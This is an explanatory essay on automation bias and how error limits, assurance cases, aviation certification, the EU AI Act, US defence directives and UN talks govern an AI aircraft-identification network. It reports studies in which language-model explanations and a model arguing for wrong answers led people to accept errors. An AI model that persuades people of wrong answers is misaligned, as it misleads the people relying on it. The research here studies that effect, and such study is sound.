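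In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But on the most unusual apartment, people who saw a formula corrected the model's price less than people who didn't. The gap was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. In a repeat with 750 people and lower prices, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation.

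The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In another experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual mix of rooms. The warning led people to correct the model more, again by about a third of a standard deviation, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual, but in practice a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have to find them.

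Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. They chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. In many earlier studies the AI was far more accurate than people, so they would have done best by always agreeing with it.

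On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, these explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot. For the reviews, highlights chosen by a person did not significantly improve on the AI's own.

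Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, and there were 25 people in each group. The study's accuracy figures imply these rates:

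| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a weaker claim. Seeing the full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only two. People were best at catching wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

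People may treat an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw each kind on its own. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the evidence on whether explanations reduce over-reliance as conflicting, but cites several studies in which showing the AI's uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice.

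### Prediction sets

A prediction set shows a model's uncertainty by listing more than one possible answer. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such sets on 450 people. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in an online comment, and classify a name in a sentence. One group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw conformal sets, which were larger when the model was less certain. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often.

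People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people without help, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, and more accurate than people shown three labels, by 0.4 to 0.7. On the comments, this meant 59.1% accuracy instead of 55.4%. The sets helped most when they contained a single label.

The experiment didn't include a group that saw only the model's top answer, so it can't show that a set is better than a single answer. On the comments and the names, the model's top answer was right more often than the people it was helping. On the photographs, the people did better than the model. But for some objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, its sets tended to make people less accurate than those working alone.

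*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports mixed results from 600 people. Conformal sets made people less accurate than a list of the model's top predictions did on images like those in the training data, but more accurate on unfamiliar images. One possible reason is that a set gives no guidance on how to choose between its labels. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory doesn't establish the best way to use a set either.

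A designer can also require people to choose an answer from the prediction set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who sorted images into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Across the practical range of settings, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could also answer "other".

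This rule harms anyone who would have chosen the right answer unaided but finds it missing from the set. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to limit how often this happens, but reports a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm. The rule would suit the aircraft network poorly because it has only two labels. A set with one label would leave the operator no choice, so the five errors that the network did not refer would all go uncorrected.

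### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task much like the operator's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

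Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that knowing a little about AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they see its limits as they learn more. But these rates include changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on advice rather than error. People with more experience of AI may also differ in other ways.

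In the harder rounds, which gave participants less time or hid more of the aircraft, they changed their answer about three percentage points more often. Because both time and visibility varied, this difference doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

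In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. After adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

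The result suggests that military education may help, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to West Point. The cadets also took part three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and they were students rather than experienced operators.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the figure seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The number of trials counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

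Rejecting correct automated output and relying on faulty output have both contributed to deaths. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice had favoured the automated settings.

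### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A more reliable network can make people worse at catching its remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

One likely reason is that people check less carefully when they rarely find mistakes. An operator who checks 100 tracks a day will meet one of the aircraft network's errors about every two and a half days. If developers cut the error rate from 0.4% to 0.04%, the average wait rises to 25 days, or 2,500 tracks.

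Deferring to the network can also be sensible. Suppose an operator working alone labels 98% of tracks correctly, and the operator's errors are independent of the network's. If the network's error rate is 0.4%, they disagree on about 2.4% of tracks, and the network is right in 84% of those disagreements. If its error rate is 0.04%, it is right in 98% of disagreements. An operator who always defers will be right more often than one who never defers, but will catch none of the network's errors.

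The better network may still be safer overall. Even if the operator catches none of its errors, only 0.04% of tracks end up with a wrong label, compared with 0.2% if the operator catches half the errors at the higher rate. But if the safety case is based on the operator still catching half, its estimate will be 0.02%, half the actual rate.

People also need to find out when the advice was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss some of their answers with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer in some groups and for the wrong one in others. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the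 always-wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

Bansal et al. and Cresswell et al. both showed participants the correct answer after each case. An air-defence operator may not get this feedback in time to learn from it, so the results may overstate how well people would do without it.

The experiment by Jones and colleagues also shows that people still over-rely on language models. Other findings are less certain to apply to current systems, because Bansal and colleagues used a text classifier from 2019 and the trials of prediction sets used similarly old image and text classifiers. The age of the technology matters less for the aircraft experiments, because the researchers controlled whether the advice was right.

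### Remedies and their evidence

**Training** might reduce over-reliance, as the West Point results suggest. But if the pattern Horowitz and Kahn found is causal, a short introduction to AI could increase reliance before deeper knowledge reduces it. Training could instead target particular habits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people using a language model that gave them plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often didn't read the task carefully at the start and copied whole paragraphs from its answers.

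Designers can also require people to judge for themselves before they see the advice. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people estimate every price before seeing the model. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who did not. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to judge before or after seeing the model, so the improvement could have another cause. Judging first doesn't prevent automation bias, either. Participants in the aircraft experiments and in the study by Jones and colleagues all answered before they received advice, and many still switched to a wrong answer.

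Another remedy is to refer only uncertain cases to the operator, who then has fewer tracks to check and more reason to check them. Bansal and colleagues tested a milder version, in which the AI explained only its own answer when it was confident and also gave the case for the alternative when it was unsure. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 cases on which it was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often on those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

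People who doubt an answer still have to find a better one. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 uncertain reviews, so a person who decided those cases alone would have had to get more than 72% of them right to do better. Cresswell and colleagues found that people working without help were also least accurate on the cases where the model gave the largest sets. The aircraft network might likewise refer tracks that the operator finds hard, for example because rain has blurred the camera image. Referral would also miss any error the network makes with high confidence, like the AI's error on the eighth review.

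## What certification rules and military policy require

The air-defence unit now has error limits for the aircraft network in different conditions, a rule for referring doubtful tracks, a fallback, and experiments on how well people catch mistakes. Before anyone uses the network, someone has to judge whether this evidence is enough. Civil regulators and armed forces have different rules for that judgement. A rule can set a maximum failure rate, prescribe a way of working, or require a particular official to accept the risk.

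### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "the network is acceptably safe as an aid to the operators defending this base", into narrower claims that can each be supported by a test result, a proof or other evidence. The case also includes the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions behind that reasoning.

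Suppose the unit's commanders will accept a wrong label on at most 0.2% of tracks after all the safeguards have acted. A short case for the network might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The network mislabels at most 0.36% of tracks in clear daylight and 1.8% at night or in rain | 12 errors on 3,000 labelled tracks | An enemy whose aircraft behave differently from those in the test |
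| Speed errors of up to 5 metres per second never change the label on the listed tracks | A verifier's proofs | Rounding on the deployed computer |
| The system refers doubtful tracks to the operator | Prediction sets checked on held-out tracks | Errors the network makes with high confidence |
| The system withholds its label outside the approved conditions | Tests of the rain gauge and the switching rule | A condition that nobody listed |
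| The label does not depend on the brightness of the sky | Experiments that change the brightness and run the network again | Effects that appear only in combination |
| Operators correct at least half of the wrong labels | Trials with trained operators | Errors so rare that operators stop checking |

In clear daylight, the first and last claims together leave at most 0.18% of tracks with a wrong label, which meets the limit. At night or in rain they leave 0.9%, more than four times the limit. The commanders could approve the network for daylight only, or ask for safeguards that catch 89% of the errors in the other conditions. The proofs and the brightness experiments make the assumptions behind this calculation more credible, though they aren't part of it. For example, they give some reason to think that a slightly faulty radar or an unusually bright day won't push the error rate above the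 limit.

An assurance case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have since proposed that people preparing a case search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each one. The last column of the table starts such a list.

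### AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York published a template for the machine-learning part of a safety case in 2021. They called it Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, or AMLAS. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: developers identify the safety requirements that the wider system places on the network, and describe where and how people will use it.
2. Requirements: they turn these into measurable requirements for the network, such as the largest acceptable share of airliners labelled "military", including in rain.
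3. Data: they specify what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Learning: they train the network and justify their choice of design and training method.
5. Verification: they check the network against its requirements with data kept out of development, with formal proofs, or with both.
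6. Deployment: they install the network in the wider system, test it there and monitor whether the assumptions still hold.

Each stage comes with a partly written argument for the developers to complete. If they find a failure at a late stage, they return to an earlier one. For example, if the aircraft network failed verification on night tracks, its developers could collect more night tracks and retrain it, but they would then need fresh tracks for verification.

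AMLAS doesn't determine what error rate is acceptable. The 0.2% limit has to come from an analysis of the whole air-defence system, including what happens after a wrong label.

### Why aviation's software rules don't fit

Aviation regulators set the acceptable probability of a failure according to the harm it could do. For large aeroplanes, their guidance links severity, probability and software development as follows:

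| Worst effect of the failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

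Engineers calculate these probabilities from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and sensors. Software doesn't wear out, and no practical test could demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Regulators therefore require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure could do more harm, instead of asking for a failure probability.

That process relies on features that neural networks lack, such as requirements that developers can trace to lines of code. Tests of Level A software must also exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition within a decision can affect its outcome. The code that runs a network consists mostly of repeated multiplications and additions, so a few inputs may exercise all of it, and a network that labels every airliner "military" could pass the test.

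### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked on this problem with Daedalean, a Swiss company that developed neural networks for aircraft. Their first joint report, published in 2020, used landing guidance as its example. A camera photographs the ground ahead, a network finds the corners of the runway, and conventional software combines the results from successive images. Their second report, published in 2021, examined a network that detects other aircraft.

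The landing example shows why a network's error rate on single images can't be compared directly with aviation's targets. A network that processes ten images a second and is wrong on one in 10,000 makes an error about every 17 minutes. If errors were independent, four in a row would occur far less than once in a billion hours, so the conventional software could safely ignore brief disagreements. But fog can spoil a whole series of images. The safety case therefore needs evidence about runs of errors, which a limit for single images doesn't provide.

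EASA and Daedalean proposed a W-shaped development process for neural networks. Ordinary development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. In the W, developers specify and collect the data, train the network and verify it. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.

EASA's "learning assurance" objectives, expanded in a 2024 concept paper, require developers to define the operating conditions in measurable terms, show that the data represent them, and monitor whether inputs stay within them during use. Developers must also give a numerical bound on how well the network will generalise to new data. For large networks, bounds calculated from the training data alone are often too loose to be useful, so this objective is hard to meet without a large independent test set.

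The paper sets separate explainability objectives for different audiences. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough information to examine how the network produced its outputs. A pilot needs an explanation that is clear, relevant and early enough to act on. EASA does not prescribe a method, so a developer who offers saliency maps still has to justify relying on them. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more independent systems for later.

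In November 2025, EASA began to turn the guidance into formal rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, open for comment until February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal to incorporate the general specifications into the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic management.

Industry has been working on its own standard since 2019 through SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation. Their joint document, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, describes a development process for aircraft products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The first edition concentrates on networks that learn from labelled examples and leaves out systems that keep changing their weights in service.

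### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or acting as a safety component in a medical device. Three of its articles cover much the same ground as the aircraft network's safety case:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. Developers must also help the people overseeing it to stay aware of automation bias.
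- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy. Developers choose the measure and declare the result, so an honest declaration of 90% could be lawful for one use and inadequate for another. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The experiments on automation bias suggest that being aware of the bias may not be enough for those people to catch errors.

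These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The three articles don't apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, but the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. EASA's proposals are part of that work.

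The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the air-defence unit would have no duties under it. If the developers adapted the network for a civil airport, the exclusion would no longer cover it.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on weapons that select or attack targets with some autonomy. The armed services must test such weapons under realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The services must also monitor weapons in use and retest them when the design or surroundings change enough to require it.

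Another provision requires testing to show that the services can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data, which would let them correct a fault discovered in combat. Reprogramming a neural network usually changes its weights, though, and the error limit applied only to the old weights. The directive requires further testing after a change, but a unit under attack may have little time to collect and label 3,000 new tracks.

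The directive requires weapons to be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". According to its glossary, this means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifically not achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it assigns an under secretary to oversee research priorities that include minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

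The directive does require safety work under Military Standard 882E, which comes closer to setting a numerical limit. That standard sorts hazards by severity and probability, and requires a more senior official to accept a larger risk. For software, it uses the program's degree of control instead of its probability of failure, and requires more rigorous analysis and testing as that control and the possible harm increase. Like the civil aviation rules, it requires a demanding process when nobody can establish a failure rate.

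Designers must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must make broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility lets one policy cover both a missile and a swarm of drones, but also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a design breaks the rule.

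Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

The aircraft network would probably not need the review. As long as the operator chooses each target, the directive classes the system as semi-autonomous, even if the network identifies and prioritises the aircraft. If the unit added an operator-supervised mode that automatically shot down incoming missiles in a mass attack on its base, that could be exempt too. The testing requirements would still apply in both cases. But a mistaken label could be fatal, and the senior officials might never have examined the network.

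### What changed in Washington in 2026

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of it. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary about the risks a rapid update would pose to American and allied personnel. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement.

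The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. Congress must also receive notice of any waiver. Neither requirement guarantees that the public will learn of a change.

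The memorandum NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but sets no numerical standard for any of them. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Developers have no representative sample of those outside conditions to test. The memorandum orders officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days and allows them to keep some secret.

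The memorandum's section on accountability is narrower than its title suggests. It prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, requires respect for civil liberties, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for meeting those obligations. It does not create a similar duty for wrong target labels. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes in its introduction that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command and not with external regulators.

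In April, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a person initiating actions in current practice, and foresees systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It also suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. These passages come from a chapter on the future, so they do not by themselves authorise such a system. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions.

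Counter-drone policy has put more weight on speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Every approval step gets a responsible owner and a deadline, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. These rules are reasonable when drones are attacking a base, but they make refusing a request more work, and a reviewer who wants another month of testing has to defend the delay.

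Requiring a good process also has little effect if nobody follows it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI guidelines. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. But the auditors also found that the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised positions.

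### The Senate's draft

A Senate committee has proposed putting more of these requirements into law through the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help identify recurring errors that no single unit would notice.

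The draft requires records of the data and the logic behind target selection. For the aircraft network, the data could include the sensor readings, the scores and the version of the weights. An investigator could rerun the network with these to reproduce a mistake. The logic is harder to record because the network has no written rules and a standard explanation method may misdescribe what it computed.

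The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. It would have more to test, but the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The draft may never become law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed its own version in July, while the Senate failed to open debate on the committee's version. In mid-November, staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't enact one before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and lawmakers must start again.

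### Britain and NATO

British policy emphasizes individual officials more. After the Nimrod review, the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority and a system of "duty holders", senior officers who are personally accountable for risks to life from the aircraft under their command. A duty holder who considers a risk unacceptable can stop the flying.

The ministry's directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, applied a similar idea to AI in 2024. Each main defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees its AI's compliance with the ministry's ethical principles. Project teams must assess risks and gather evidence throughout a system's life, and riskier systems need closer scrutiny. Under the directive, the acceptable error rate is decided separately for each system.

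NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle closely resembles the Pentagon's, which calls for well-defined uses and for testing systems within those uses throughout their lives. NATO's principles also require "clear human responsibility" but don't specify which official should hold it, so member states have to decide that in their own rules, as Britain has done.

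### The UN talks

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, so armed forces using them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), countries disagree about whether to add specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines and blinding lasers.

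Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian news report that relays The Washington Post, describes the last day of closed talks in Geneva in September 2026. Three unnamed people familiar with the meetings said that the American and Russian delegations had a draft text stripped of requirements for AI systems to act "predictably" and "reliably", and of a duty for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The words "predictably" and "reliably" would not have specified what an engineer should measure. The duty to check targets was more concrete, and an inspector could have looked for evidence that someone had followed it.

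The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

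A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a test of predictability. The aircraft network might pass a test that required a stable error rate within approved conditions, but fail one that required someone to foresee each mistake.

### A number, a process or a named person

These rules differ in how they divide the work between figures, procedures and people:

| Rule | Number | Process | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
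| Civil aviation | Maximum probability for each severity of failure, but none for software | Detailed development and testing objectives | The regulator approves, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the design |
| EU AI Act | Developers declare an accuracy that they choose | Risk management, documentation and testing | Users of the system assign trained overseers |
| Directive 3000.09 | None, apart from the hazard grades in the standard it cites | Realistic testing, monitoring and legal review | Three senior officials approve some weapons |
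| NSPM-11 | None | Standard testing methods, which officials had to write | Commanders and agency heads, for civil liberties |
| Senate draft | None | Testing, records and an incident repository | Commanders and operators |
| JSP 936 | None | Risk assessment and evidence throughout a system's life | A senior officer in each organisation |
| NATO principles | None | Testing within defined uses | A responsible human, whom NATO does not specify |

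The UN talks have not yet produced an instrument to compare.

The unit's commanders could not use any of the military rules to decide whether 12 errors on 3,000 tracks is acceptable. Setting one error limit for every weapon would have drawbacks. A wrong label matters less if the next step is a radio call than if it is a missile launch, and an error rate measured in peacetime may not hold in war. A published limit could also help an enemy work out how the weapon behaves.

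Aviation deals with the first problem by setting a different probability for each severity of harm. Defence ministries could similarly set a maximum rate of unintended attacks for each type of use, keeping the figure secret where necessary. If the limit for attacks on airliners were one in a million engagements, checking it by the rule of three would require about three million realistic trials without a mistake. Officials would therefore have to rely on the development process for most of their confidence, as aviation regulators do with software. They could demand direct statistical evidence for less extreme figures, such as the 0.2% of tracks that may keep a wrong label.

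## Whether error limits make anyone accountable

Suppose the air-defence commander approves the aircraft network for use at night and in rain, even though the safety case shows that too many wrong labels would remain in those conditions. One wet night, the network labels an airliner "military", the operator accepts the label, and the unit shoots the airliner down. The argument that error limits make someone accountable for this has four steps:

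1. A stated limit tells people in advance how the network can fail and how often.
2. Whoever approves or uses the network can therefore foresee the harm.
3. Someone who could foresee a harm, and had the power to prevent it, has to answer for it.
4. Records and explanations show afterwards whether the fault lay in the design, the approval or the use.

The argument works well against this commander, who without the limits could have claimed that nobody knew rain was a problem.

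It would be harder to judge a commander who approved the network for daylight only and whose unit shot down an airliner at noon. That error would fall within the accepted limit, so an inquiry would have to ask whether anyone should have accepted the limit.

### Control in advance

Van Diggelen told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that people can control a machine before it acts as well as while it acts. Under what he calls prior control, a person thinks through what might happen on a mission and tells the machine what to do in each case. The machine then follows these instructions on its own, much as members of a human team do. This lets people make the decision while they still have time to think. Ramchurn told the same hearing that it is irresponsible to make people take decisions alongside machines that decide in less than a second.

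Prior control works only if the person can anticipate how the machine will behave, and an error limit gives them part of that knowledge. Van Diggelen would still not let machines make decisions that affect human values and that nobody planned for.

A commander can also use the limit to restrict a weapon. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute lists several possible restrictions in the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), the transcript of an earlier hearing. Commanders can let a weapon search for ten minutes instead of three hours, fence off an area, warn civilians to stay away, or keep a supervisor who can intervene. If a weapon used the aircraft network to examine 100 tracks an hour at night, the 1.8% limit would allow 5.4 wrong labels in three hours but only 0.3 in ten minutes.

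Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, argued at that hearing that a minister who delegates a decision to a well-tested and well-understood system remains accountable, as ministers are whenever they authorise lethal force. Charles Ovink, of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, agreed that the minister would be legally responsible. But he said it was an open question how far people can answer for a system's deviations that they could not reasonably be expected to understand.

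In 2008, the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the requirement in 2017 because it didn't have enough weapons that met it. The published limit let critics see exactly what the Pentagon had abandoned, but it didn't prevent the change.

Lord Grocott, a member of the committee, compared AI to a bayonet, which is no use if it bends. Ovink replied that a bayonet can fail in only a few ways, which its user can anticipate. But a few stickers on a stop sign can make a driverless car read it completely differently. So even if two weapons fail equally often, one's failures may be much harder for its user to anticipate.

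### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" is the principle that people, rather than computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term without specifying what counts as control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process without controlling it. They propose two conditions a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

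**Tracking** means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If a commander wants to spare airliners, the system's behaviour should change when the aircraft is an airliner. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its answers were good, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals.

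No real system responds correctly every time, so the philosophers accept that people may have to set a threshold for how reliable a system must be. An error limit can express that threshold, but a low error rate doesn't prove that a system meets the tracking condition. For example, the wolf classifier would pass any test in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did.

**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it does and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person doesn't have to be in control at the moment of harm. Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars, but they are responsible for the earlier decision to drink. A commander who approved the aircraft network for night use may be responsible for a shootdown that happens while the commander is asleep.

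Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers know the system's limits but assume commanders will take them into account. Commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system because they lack training. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Giving commanders an error limit they understand would fix this particular failure.

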